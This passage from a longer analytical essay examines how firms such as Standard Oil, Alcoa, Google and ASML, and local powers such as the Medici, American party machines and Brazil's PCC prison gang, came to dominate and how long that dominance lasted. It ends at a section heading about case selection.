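A firm with a patent can stop its rivals from copying its product because courts will enforce the patent, whereas Britain could not stop Germany from building dreadnoughts, and the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. Partly because of patents, a few firms have held nearly all of a market for decades. Researchers have also followed hundreds of leading firms, so we can check how unusual the famous monopolies were, which is much harder to do for conquerors.

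### How one firm gets nearly all of a market

Economies of scale give the largest firm the lowest costs. If a factory costs $100 million a year to run however much it makes, plus $1 for each unit, then at 100 million units a year each unit costs $2. A rival that has the same factory but sells only 10 million units has to charge $11 to break even. The large firm can charge $3 and still make a profit of $100 million a year, while the rival has no way to grow. In many industries these savings run out at a modest size, which leaves room for several firms.

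A firm can also control an input that its rivals need, as the Dutch company did with nutmeg trees, or sign exclusive contracts with the businesses that reach customers. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year as the only seller, but it and a rival would earn $30 million each if they competed. The firm would pay a distributor up to $70 million a year to keep the rival out, while the rival would pay at most $30 million to get in. The established firm can therefore win the contract even if its product is no better.

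A patent forbids copying for a fixed period. In the United States, this period was 17 years from the grant for most of the twentieth century, and it is now generally 20 years from the application. Both are shorter than the 25 years the duration test requires.

Finally, some products have network effects, which make them more valuable to each user as more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges. A railway gains more from using a particular track width when more of the lines it connects to use the same width.

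### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur showed how falling costs and network effects can let a firm gain control of a market through luck. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models customers who choose one after another between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them.

A small version has two products, A and B. Before any sales, A is worth $9 more than B to half of all customers, and B is worth $9 more than A to the other half. Each buyer of a product adds $2 to its value for everyone who comes later. Customers arrive in random order and buy whichever product is worth more to them at that moment.

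At first, everyone buys their favourite. But if A gets five buyers ahead, its lead is worth $10, which is more than the $9 that someone who prefers B would gain by choosing B. From then on, everyone buys A.

Until then, A's lead rises or falls by one with each customer, as in a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is five ahead. When A leads by k buyers, its chance of winning is

(k + 5)/10.

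A's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises to 70% if the first two customers both happen to like A. The contest lasts 25 customers on average. If A wins on the 25th, it has made 15 sales and B has made 10. After 1,000 customers, A has made 990 sales, or 99%, although the two products were equally popular at the start.

B may still lose even if it is later improved. If its maker made it worth $100 more to everyone, the next customer would still get $1,960 more from A's larger group of users. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that such an outcome can be inefficient, hard to predict from supply and demand, and hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

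Sceptics doubt that this often leaves people with a bad product. An article on FindLaw, a legal reference site, points out that lock-in is harmful only if there is a better alternative that people know about and could switch to fairly cheaply. This objection matters less for our question, since a firm can also control a market with a good product. A bigger weakness of the example is that every new user adds as much value as the last. If the benefit from other users stopped growing at $8, it could never outweigh a $9 difference in taste, and both products would survive.

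Firms that understand the model also don't have to wait for luck, because they can give a product away to get the first users. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt, who later ran Google, said that Sun Microsystems had launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

### Four firms that came to dominate

The table gives approximate market shares for four firms that had nearly all of a market at some point.

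| Firm | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | American oil-refining capacity | 10% in 1870, 90–95% in 1880, 82% in 1899, 70% in 1906, 64% in 1911 |
| Alcoa | New aluminium made in the United States | 100% from 1893 to 1940, 51% of capacity in 1950 |
| Google | American general web searches | A third to a half in 2005, 80% in 2009, 89% in 2020 |
| ASML | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines worldwide | 100% since the first sale |

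### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, when almost anyone with a little money could open a refinery. Standard shipped enough oil to promise the railways full trains on a regular schedule, which were cheaper to run than occasional wagonloads. In return, the railways gave it secret rebates.

In 1872 three railways and a small group of refiners, including Standard, agreed on a much more aggressive scheme called the South Improvement Company. The public rate for carrying a barrel of crude oil to Cleveland would be 80 cents. Standard would get back 40 cents on each of its own barrels, plus another 40 cents on each barrel a competitor shipped there. Oil producers refused to sell to the group, and the scheme collapsed before it moved any oil. But while it still seemed likely to go ahead, Standard bought 22 of the 26 other refineries in Cleveland.

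By 1880 Standard Oil had bought or allied itself with most of the large refiners elsewhere. The economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argue that the railways favoured Standard because it helped them maintain their own cartel. It moved its shipments between lines so that each railway got its agreed share of the traffic. Other economists emphasise Standard's efficiency, and the price of kerosene, its main product, did fall by more than half between 1870 and 1885. Both explanations are probably right. Large refineries and ordinary rebates lowered Standard's costs, while the planned payments on competitors' oil would have raised those competitors' costs.

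Standard's share was falling well before the government broke it up. In 1901 drillers found a huge oilfield at Spindletop, in Texas, where hostile state laws made it hard for Standard to operate. New companies, including Gulf and the firm that became Texaco, grew up around the Texas fields. Demand was also shifting from kerosene to fuel oil and petrol, which helped newcomers compete. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard to split into 34 companies.

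### Alcoa

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, began in 1888 with a patent on a way to extract aluminium cheaply with an electric current, which Charles Martin Hall had discovered two years earlier. Alcoa drove its only American competitor out of business with a patent lawsuit, and by 1893 it was the country's only producer of new aluminium. The last of its important early patents expired in 1909, but nobody else made new aluminium in the United States until the 1940s.

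Alcoa had used its protected years to buy good deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and cheap hydroelectric power. Some of its contracts barred power companies from supplying other aluminium makers, until a court settlement banned such terms in 1912. Alcoa also built new capacity before customers needed it, which left little room for a second firm. A French group started a plant in North Carolina but ran short of money when the First World War began, and Alcoa bought the site in 1915. Tariffs made imported European aluminium more expensive.

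The government sued Alcoa in 1937. When Judge Learned Hand ruled against it in 1945, his decision depended heavily on how he defined the market. Alcoa had over 90% of the market for new aluminum, including imports. It had about 64% if he counted recycled scrap as well, and 33% if he also left out the aluminum Alcoa used in its own products. Hand thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. He chose the first definition, partly because Alcoa had made most of the aluminum that later became scrap.

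The Second World War did more than the lawsuit to end the monopoly. Reynolds, a maker of aluminium foil, began producing its own metal in 1941 with a government loan. The government also paid for many new plants, which Alcoa built and ran. After the war, the government sold or leased most of these plants to Reynolds and another newcomer, Kaiser, and Alcoa licensed important patents to its new competitors for free. By 1950 Alcoa had about half of American capacity, so a judge saw no need to break it up.

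### Google search

Google began in 1998, several years after Yahoo and AltaVista. It ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which gave better results than its rivals' methods. As more people used it, Google gathered more data on which results they clicked, and this helped it improve further and sell more advertising. It used part of the money to pay phone makers, browser developers and network operators to make Google their default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, much of it to Apple.

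In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Some evidence that defaults matter came from Microsoft's browser, Edge, where Microsoft's Bing is the default search engine and handled about 80% of searches. This share overstates the effect of defaults, because many people who prefer Google probably also use its browser, Chrome. But Bing would be very unlikely to do nearly so well on Edge if defaults didn't matter.

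*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google may no longer sign exclusive default contracts, and its default deals can last only one year. It has to share parts of its web index and its user data with qualified competitors, which can also buy its search results, at first for up to 40% of their queries. Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reports that the government had wanted Google to sell Chrome and possibly Android, its phone operating system, but the judge refused.

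Sharma thinks the limits on Google's contracts will achieve little because Google can still pay for default placement, and notes that the court accepted that nobody could outbid it. We would expect this from the example of exclusive contracts above, since a monopolist has more to lose than a newcomer has to gain.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google did not yet have to hand over any data when it appealed that May. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that a technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies would qualify.

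Google argues that it won through better products and that Apple was free to choose another search engine. The government and most of the states have also appealed, because they want to stop Google from paying to be the default. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states say Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google was still arguing in early October that the court should throw out the verdict.

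People now also ask AI chatbots many of their questions, so the market is harder to define. If chatbots count as search engines, Google's share is lower than the 89% it had in 2020. Google wants the court to deny AI companies such as OpenAI access to its search data, because their products did not exist in the period the case covers. Sharma doubts that independent AI companies will take much of Google's market power, because Google remains the default search engine on most phones and Apple has agreed to build Google's AI model, Gemini, into its voice assistant.

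### ASML

ASML, a Dutch company founded in 1984, makes lithography machines, which project the pattern of a chip onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The most advanced older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second.

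In the 1990s Nikon and Canon of Japan were the leading lithography firms. American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, and in 1997 the chipmaker Intel organised a consortium to fund more. ASML was able to join in 1999, but the Japanese firms were not. Nikon developed prototypes and then gave up, while Canon never developed one. ASML kept going through more than a decade of delays and spent over €6 billion. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to buy 23% of the company and help pay for its research. Chipmakers began using EUV for mass production in 2018 and 2019.

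Patents protect parts of these machines, but scale and know-how probably matter more. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, at well over €100 million each, to a handful of customers. A second supplier would have to spend billions of euros for a share of those sales. It would also need suppliers as good as Zeiss, the German firm that spent many years learning to make ASML's mirrors. The Gillis make a similar argument about stealth fighters.

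China has a stronger reason than any private firm to pay this cost, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell it an EUV machine. Chinese chipmakers have partly worked around the ban by using older machines to print a pattern in several steps, which is slower and wastes more chips. In December 2025 a Reuters investigation reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, ASML will have been the only supplier of EUV machines for mass production for at least 11 years, and probably longer, because a laboratory machine that can make a few chips is still far from a reliable product.

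### How pioneers usually do

These four firms are famous because they won, so we need to know what happened to other firms. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Golder and Tellis searched old magazines and books for the first firm to sell in each category, because surviving firms often describe themselves as the first. In one large business database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers.

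In the 36 categories where the pioneer's fate could be studied in detail, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under the original brand. Only 11% were still the market leader, and pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for only five years.

Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute about half of the difference between that figure and their own to the earlier studies' omission of failed firms, and most of the rest to mistakes about who came first. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought their 47% failure rate was too high, since many start-ups disappear because their owners sell them at a profit. It is fair to object to calling these sales failures, but a pioneer that sells up has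 still not kept control of its market. The sample favoured pioneers, because the researchers deliberately included categories with stable leaders or well-known pioneers.

The firms that led a category when it first started growing quickly did much better. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but only 8% failed and 53% were still leading when the study ended. Golder and Tellis think these firms succeeded because they invested heavily in large-scale production and marketing.

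### How long leaders last

Leading firms often stay ahead for decades, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are better than their rivals. If the market shares of two equally good firms rise and fall by chance, the one that is ahead can easily stay ahead for 20 years, because a random process often takes a very long time to return to its starting point.

In *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, Sutton (2004) followed the leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to lifts, for about 23 years from the mid-1970s. In 11 of the industries, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years of the start of his count. Chance alone would have produced about 14.7 such changes, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so the result is reasonably consistent with chance.

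Another of his tests gave clearer evidence of lasting leadership. In 18 industries, the top two firms had swapped places early enough for him to divide the remaining years into two halves. If chance alone decided their rank, they would have been expected to swap again during the second half in nine industries, but they did so in only five. Sutton concluded that leaders lasted somewhat longer than they would by chance, though he found no single cause. Market shares hardly moved in margarine, where firms copied each other's new products immediately, but shifted greatly in cash registers, where the technology changed several times.

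Sutton's results suggest that the 25-year test is less demanding for firms than for kings. About three-quarters of the market leaders he studied stayed ahead of the runner-up for 15 years, though much of that could be luck. Most of them did not control their market, but in the four most concentrated industries, which come closest to monopoly, no leader lost its place.

Dennis Mueller studied profits, which may show whether competition wears down an advantage even when market shares look stable. In *The Determinants of Persistent Profits* (Mueller 1983), he began with the 1,000 largest American manufacturing companies of 1950. By 1972, only 583 were still independent. Other companies had bought 384 of them, 19 had gone into liquidation, and 14 had vanished from the records. Survival was much more common among the larger companies, at 84% for the largest 200 and 46% for the smallest 500 or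 so.

For the survivors, he compared each company's profit rate with the average and projected where it would eventually settle. If competition removed all unusual profits, every company should have settled at about the same level. Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* reports that they did not, and that companies whose profits stayed high tended to have large market shares and distinctive products. One exception was Amalgamated Sugar, which Mueller projected would earn a return 53% above average, although it had only 2.4% of its market in 1950 (*The persistence of market power*, Mueller 1986).

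*Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (Gschwandtner, 2004) repeated this kind of analysis for four periods between 1950 and 1999, with 88 to 137 companies in each. In the first period, the most profitable third of companies started with profits 39% above the norm and were projected to settle at 15% above it. In the last period, the figures were 106% and 70%. Competition therefore removed some of their extra profit, but about two-fifths of it in the first period and two-thirds in the last seemed likely to persist.

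These studies suggest that being first in a market is a poor way to gain control of it, but that a firm that already has a large share often keeps an advantage for decades. Very few of the firms studied ever had a position close to Alcoa's.

### Does the last mover win?

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that it is better to be the last mover than the first. The last mover makes the last great improvement in a market and then earns monopoly profits for years or decades. Golder and Tellis's study gives his argument some support, because the leaders at the end of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneers.

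But this figure is based only on firms that eventually won, and leaves out those that entered just as late and failed. Golder and Tellis suggest that early entrants may do better than both the first firms and the late ones, which fits Thiel's claim about pioneers but not his advice to be last.

The four monopolies also don't clearly show whether being first helps a firm control a market. Google and Standard Oil entered their markets late, while Alcoa was the first American firm to sell cheap, pure aluminium. ASML was late to lithography but first to sell EUV machines, so it could support either view.

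Nobody can tell which firm is the last mover until the market stops changing. In 1899 Standard Oil looked like the last great American oil company, and two years later drillers struck oil at Spindletop. If we call a firm the last mover only when nobody has displaced it, the claim that last movers win is true by definition. Thiel's practical advice to start with a small market and build a lasting advantage is more useful than that claim.

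He also warns that monopolists tend to claim they are a small part of a huge industry, as Google can by comparing itself with all advertising. Judge Hand faced the same problem of defining the market when he had to decide whether to count scrap aluminium.

### Firms and governments

All four firms depended on laws that others made and enforced. Alcoa relied on American courts to enforce its rights to its patents and bauxite, and on American tariffs to protect its prices. Google's default deals are contracts, which a court can limit or cancel. ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to export its best machines. The Dutch and English East India companies had armies to defend what they had taken, but none of these four firms could have resisted its government by force.

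A government that can end a monopoly may take a long time to do so. The United States sued Standard Oil 36 years after its founding, when the company's market share was already falling. Google's rivals still had none of its data more than five years after the government sued Google in 2020. Governments may also want a monopoly to continue. ASML's monopoly lets the United States and its allies deny China advanced chipmaking machines by controlling a single supplier.

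Christiano expected that a dominant firm would have its assets confiscated before it could take everyone else's. The American government has treated dominant firms less harshly. When it broke up Standard Oil, Rockefeller kept his shares in all 34 successors, and they soon became much more valuable. But none of these dominant firms came close to threatening the state, so we can infer little from them about how a government would treat one that did.

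A firm needs a market share above half to pass the third test, and a share of 90% is much more convincing.

| Test | Standard Oil | Alcoa | Google search | ASML in EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Real boundary | Passes for American refining | Passes, but partly because of tariffs | Doubtful since AI chatbots | Doubtful: older machines can do some of the work |
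| Superior to all rivals combined | Passes in 1880, weaker by 1911 | Passes until 1940 | Passes: nine times their searches | Passes: no rivals yet |
| Lasts 25 years | Passes: above 60% for about 31 years | Passes: 47 years | Not yet: above 80% since 2009 | Not yet: mass production since 2018 |

Of the four firms, Alcoa has the strongest claim to a decisive strategic advantage. It held its market for 31 years after its last important early patent expired, and lost it only when the government paid for its competitors' plants. But it controlled aluminium only in the United States. Paul Héroult discovered the same process in France in the same year as Hall, and European firms used it throughout Alcoa's monopoly.

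## Control of a city: the Medici, party machines and a prison gang

American manufacturers had to deal with Alcoa because nobody else in the country made new aluminium. In a city, a family, party or gang can become just as hard to avoid without being richer or better armed than its rivals. The Medici gained control of Florence by being the only link between groups that distrusted one another and couldn't act together without the family. A Brazilian prison gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), gained control of São Paulo's criminal world by being the only body able to punish people who broke the rules. American party machines used some of both methods.

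### How the Medici were connected

In the early fifteenth century Florence was a republic whose governing council changed every two months. Officials drew its members' names from bags, but only after committees had decided whose names could go in. From 1382 a group of old families, later led by the Albizzi, dominated this system. The banker Cosimo de' Medici displaced them in 1434, although he held the republic's highest office for only six months in his life.

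Padgett and Ansell looked for the source of Cosimo de' Medici's power in his supporters' marriages and business dealings in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (1993). They identified 215 politically important families, counting everyone with the same surname as one family. The historian Dale Kent's *The Rise of the Medici* recorded at least one marriage or business tie for 92 of them.

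The Medici side and its opponents were about equally rich. In 1427 the median family had 20,874 florins on the Medici side and 21,053 among their opponents, compared with 9,052 among neutral families. People at the time saw the Medici as champions of the "new men", whose families had only recently begun to hold high office. The Medici side did have more new men than its opponents, but it also had many old families.

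The sides differed much more in how their members were connected. Padgett and Ansell grouped the 92 families by their marriage and business ties, not by their politics. Several groups had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93% of the families in those groups joined the Medici party. Of the other families that took a side, 82% joined the opponents.

They also measured how far each party depended on a single family as a go-between. The measure is 1 if all contact between the other families has to pass through one family, and 0 if no family is more of a go-between than any other. For marriages, the Medici party scored 0.36 and its opponents 0.18. For business ties, the scores were 0.43 and 0.20.

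The Medici's supporters could have reduced this dependence by marrying or trading with one another, but they had little wish to. The Medici mostly married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with new men in their own quarter, San Giovanni. Only 14% of their marriages were within the quarter, compared with 59% of their business ties. For four of the leading opposing families, the figures were 36% of marriages and 31% of business ties. The old families looked down on the new men and seldom met them, so each half of the party needed the Medici to deal with the other.

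The Medici's opponents had intermarried so much that several families of equal rank could claim to lead. In a crisis, each family consulted its own relatives and heard conflicting advice.

Padgett and Ansell don't think Cosimo designed his party. In 1378 wool workers briefly took over the city, and some old families, including the Medici, cooperated with the regime that followed. When the other old families regained power in 1382, they refused to marry these collaborators, who had to look for partners outside their own neighbourhoods. Then wars with Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 brought ruinous taxes, which officials assessed neighbourhood by neighbourhood. New men organised in religious brotherhoods to protect themselves. When the government abolished the brotherhoods, the new men turned to powerful neighbours for help, and the Medici were almost the only old family that responded.

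Cosimo's manner makes his intentions hard to judge. He rarely spoke in public and typically ended meetings with something like "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Padgett and Ansell call this "robust action". By responding to requests and never stating a goal, he kept his options open and let each group of supporters believe he was on its side.

One weakness in the study is that Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, but their opponents from lists of people who were later exiled. Anyone who wrote to the Medici had a connection with them, so this method could make their party look more centred on the family than it was. The method probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two sides, because most of the marriage and business ties come from other records, such as tax returns.

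### The attempted seizure of 1434

In September 1433 the Albizzi and their allies had Cosimo arrested, and soon afterwards the government exiled him. A year later the draw for office produced a council friendly to him. On 26 September 1434 Rinaldo degli Albizzi told his supporters to bring armed men to a square, from which they would seize the government palace. (Padgett and Ansell print the year as 1433, apparently by mistake.)

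Only some of them came, and those who did could see how many were missing. While Rinaldo sent for more men, especially from the wealthy Palla Strozzi, others changed their minds and drifted away. The Medici's supporters quickly gathered to defend the palace, although Cosimo and his brother were still in Venice. Pope Eugenius IV, who was living in Florence, then persuaded Rinaldo to stand down, so the Medici's better organisation may not fully explain his defeat. The city recalled Cosimo and exiled his leading opponents.

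His family controlled Florence for the next 60 years, largely by influencing whose names went into the bags. Cosimo was also a friend of Francesco Sforza, the ruler of Milan, who could send troops. In 1478 conspirators killed one of Cosimo's grandsons but failed to overthrow the other, Lorenzo.

The Medici lost control of Florence in 1494, when Charles VIII of France invaded Italy. Lorenzo's son Piero surrendered several Florentine fortresses to him, and the outraged citizens drove Piero out. A Spanish army restored the Medici in 1512, and the Florentines expelled them again in 1527. Three years later the army of Emperor Charles V starved the city into surrender and brought them back. They soon became hereditary dukes and ruled until the main line died out in 1737.

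### Political monopolies in American cities

American cities held regular elections, but in some cities a single organisation won nearly all of them for decades. Trounstine (2008), in *Political Monopolies in American Cities*, calls this a political monopoly. It requires rules that favour whoever is already in office, and a coalition organised well enough to exploit them. By her criteria, about 30% of large American cities had one at some point.

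She includes both party machines, which traded public jobs and favours for votes, and middle-class reformers, who promised to run cities like businesses. These two kinds of organisation are usually treated as opposites.

Trounstine (2006), in *Dominant Regimes and the Demise of Urban Democracy*, defines dominance as control of nominations and election results for at least a decade. She used historians' accounts to date it in nine cities, because a popular mayor can win easily without it. She then tested statistically whether elections became less competitive in those years. The test is not fully independent, since historians may have called a machine dominant partly because it kept winning easily.

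In her account, incumbents can bias an election when voters form their opinions, when they cast their votes, and when votes turn into seats. She compares Chicago, where the Democratic machine first won the mayor's office in 1931, with San Jose, California, where reformers had a monopoly from 1944.

| What the incumbents biased | Chicago's Democratic machine | San Jose's reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ran a large police operation to gather intelligence on opponents | Their allies owned all three city newspapers by 1942 |
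| Votes | Made city workers campaign; independents needed 60,000–70,000 signatures to stand, regular party candidates 2,000–4,000 | Held elections when most farm workers were away |
| Seats | Drew districts so that white loyalists represented many Black and Latino areas | Elected the whole council citywide, and left poor areas outside the city limits |

San Jose's election dates could matter a great deal because the city had about 3,000 permanent farm workers but 40,000 at harvest time, according to one source from 1939.

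Chicago's machine could also punish people by choosing when to enforce the law. In 1933, during Prohibition, a party worker told a district leader that he sold illegal liquor and that police officers came into his saloon all the time. He had come to see the leader because he supposed the party could still "get to" him.

A party machine needed higher levels of government to supply it with jobs, much as Pacific chiefs needed foreign ships to supply guns. Frank Hague of Jersey City controlled 75,000 federal relief jobs in the 1930s because he could deliver congressmen who would vote for President Roosevelt's programmes. Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York, secured its hold only when a friendly governor gave it control of state jobs. Boston never had a citywide machine, because politicians higher up backed different local factions.

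Once secure, these coalitions served a smaller group of people. Trounstine estimates that turnout fell by about four percentage points during monopolies, after adjusting for how close each election was and other differences. The change varied widely between cities, and turnout in New Haven and Kansas City was 13 points higher in those years. Monopolies also spent a smaller share of the budget on health and welfare and a larger share on roads. In New York, the share of local government jobs held by people of Irish descent rose from 37% in 1900 to 52% in 1930, while their share of the population fell from 31% to 9%.

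### How the monopolies ended

Trounstine counts nearly 30 years of dominance in both Chicago and San Jose, but her book dates San Jose's monopoly from 1944 to 1979, or 35 years. Chicago's machine was strongest under Richard J. Daley, mayor from 1955 until he died in 1976.

She argues that monopolies eventually provoke the people they neglect into voting them out. This fits Chicago fairly well. Ralph Metcalfe, a Black congressman who had belonged to the machine, broke with Daley over police violence and kept his seat when Daley backed a challenger. In 1979 Jane Byrne beat Daley's successor in the Democratic primary, after the city failed to clear the streets in a snowstorm. Harold Washington became Chicago's first Black mayor in 1983 with overwhelming support from Black voters.

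But the machine had also lost Daley, and federal courts had begun to stop the city from hiring and firing most workers for political reasons. Voter anger alone can't explain the timing, because many Black Chicagoans had been angry since at least the early 1960s.

San Jose's newspaper came under new leadership and started to report a wider range of opinions. Residents were tired of traffic and sprawl, and many Latino neighbourhoods still lacked basic services. In 1978 voters replaced citywide council elections with districts, which gave groups outside the coalition a much better chance of winning seats.

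### The prison gang that regulates São Paulo's underworld

In October 1992 police killed 111 prisoners while putting down a riot at Carandiru, a huge prison in the city of São Paulo. The following year, eight inmates of another prison in the state founded the PCC, which promised to protect prisoners from the authorities and from one another. In 2001 it organised revolts in 29 prisons at once.

Control of the prisons gave the gang power over people outside. Almost anyone who sells drugs for a living can expect to go to prison eventually. A gang that runs the prisons can punish a dealer there for something he did on the street, and protect him if he followed its rules. The state put more people within the gang's reach by expanding its prison population from about 55,000 in the mid-1990s to more than 200,000 two decades later.

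By the mid-2000s the PCC was forbidding unauthorised killings in many of the city's poor neighbourhoods. Someone who wanted revenge had to bring the case to a hearing, where senior members often took part by mobile phone from prison. They could order a beating, exile or death, or tell both sides to drop the matter.

Over the same period, the murder rate in the state of São Paulo fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 18 in 2005 and 10 in 2010. If the gang was the only body able to punish people for killing, it might have caused part of this fall.

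Biderman, De Mello and colleagues tested the idea in *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (2019). They used calls to an anonymous crime hotline to work out when the PCC arrived in different favelas, the city's informal settlements. They then compared the change in crime there with the change over the same period in places the gang had not yet reached, and attributed the difference to the gang. They found that violent crime fell after the gang arrived.

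The comparison assumes that crime would have followed the same trend in both groups if the gang had stayed away. It would overstate the effect if the PCC tended to move into places that were already becoming safer. It would understate the effect if the gang's rules also restrained people in the comparison areas, which is likely because dealers there expected to go to the same prisons. Hotline calls also give only a rough date for the arrival of a secretive organisation.

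Several other things could have reduced murders. Young men were a shrinking share of the population, police solved more murders and imprisoned more people, and a national law of 2003 restricted guns. An earlier study, *Dry Laws and Homicides* (Biderman, De Mello and Schneider, 2010), found that making bars close early cut homicides by about 10% in towns around São Paulo.

The timing of the fall in murders makes it harder to credit the PCC with most of it. About two-thirds of the fall between 1999 and 2010 had happened by 2005, when the gang was still extending its rules to many neighbourhoods. But events in 2012 suggest that the gang did have an effect. That year a loose truce between the PCC and the police broke down, more than 100 police officers died, and murders in the city rose by about a third. The gang probably prevented many revenge killings, but nobody has convincingly measured how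 much it contributed to the fall.

### The gang's records

In *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis analysed hundreds of documents that the authorities had seized from the PCC. These describe a large business that supplied drugs to dealers on credit and used part of the profits to help members' families, for example with visits to relatives in distant prisons.

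The gang's documents also include what Lessing and Willis call "criminal criminal records", which list members' offences against the gang's rules and the punishments they received. Most punishments for unpaid debts and misconduct were non-violent, such as suspension or expulsion. Lessing and Willis argue that members accepted these punishments because the procedures seemed fair. Even a mild punishment could hurt a member, since everyone he might work with could learn about it.

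This helps explain how leaders in prison could govern so many people without constantly ordering violence. But the documents may leave out some violence, since anyone who wrote down a killing created evidence for the police. People may also have accepted expulsion quietly because they knew what could happen if they didn't.

By 2025 the PCC had an estimated 40,000 members, operated throughout Brazil and shipped cocaine to Europe. It had also moved into legal businesses. In August 2025 Brazilian authorities raided hundreds of targets in an investigation into the gang's money in the fuel trade. They said about 1,000 petrol stations had handled 52 billion reais (nearly $10 billion) between 2020 and 2024. The following month, gunmen killed Ruy Ferraz Fontes, a former head of the state's civil police who had spent years investigating the PCC.

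The gang's best-known leader, Marcola, had been in federal prisons since 2019, where he had much less contact with the outside, and in 2024 several senior members broke with him. Outside São Paulo the gang still had strong rivals, above all Comando Vermelho, a gang from Rio de Janeiro.

### Position compared with force

Rinaldo degli Albizzi and Cosimo both wanted control of Florence, but Rinaldo tried to seize it by force in 1434. A coup needs enough people to act on the same day, and people would rather stay at home if they expect the others to. The Medici avoided this problem for most of their rise because a marriage, a loan or a favour could help them on its own. Their opponents also had no obvious day on which to resist.

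The Medici did gain power by force when foreign armies fought for them. They ruled for 15 years after the Spanish army intervened in 1512, and for about two centuries after the imperial army did so in 1530, compared with 60 years after 1434. The last period was the longest partly because the dukes had troops, fortresses and the emperor's support, and no longer had to manage elections.

The PCC has used force against the state without trying to replace it. In May 2006, when officials moved hundreds of its members to a high-security prison, it launched attacks that brought São Paulo, a city of 11 million people, to a standstill and killed dozens of police and prison officers. More than 500 people died in about ten days. Most were civilians, and police killed many of them. The gang could not have collected the city's taxes or run its schools, and it has earned far more by leaving those jobs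 to the government.

| Test | Medici, 1434–94 | Chicago's machine | San Jose's reformers | PCC in São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes | Passes under Daley | Doubtful: a network of business owners, publishers and officials | Doubtful: shared rules, but members run their own businesses |
| Real boundary | Passes: the republic | Passes: the city limits | Doubtful: the winners redrew the city limits | Passes for the state's prisons, less clear outside |
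| Superior to all rivals combined | Doubtful: their rivals were as rich but badly organised | Passes, under rules that favoured it | Passes, under rules that favoured them | Probably passes among criminals since about 2006 |
| Lasts 25 years | Passes: 60 years | Passes: nearly 30 years | Passes: 30 to 35 years | Not yet: about 20 years |

The third test does not fit these cases well, because a group that holds power through its position keeps its rivals from combining. In 1434 the Medici's opponents might well have won if all of Rinaldo's supporters had come to the square.

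All four were also weaker than some actor outside their domain. A French army set off the crisis that ended the Medici's first period of rule. Illinois and the federal government could change Chicago's election laws or cut off its money, and federal courts did restrict the machine's use of public jobs. The Brazilian state has far more armed men than the PCC and can move the gang's leaders to any prison. But locking up more of the gang's members has so far given it more recruits and more people who have to follow its rules.

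## Attempts that failed, and how often they do

Most of the kings, companies and parties discussed so far won, at least for a while. A list of winners can show how people gain control, but not how likely an attempt is to succeed, because that also depends on how many others tried and failed.

Famous conquests by small forces don't show how likely such attempts are to succeed unless we also know how many failed. Five conquests would be a 50% success rate if there were ten attempts, but only 1% if there were 500.

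The failures also matter for explaining why the winners won. Suppose all five winners had local allies. If there were only five losers and none had allies, allies would look essential. But if 400 of 500 forces had allies, all five winners would have about a one-in-three chance of having them even if allies made no difference.

### Did Kokotajlo pick his cases?

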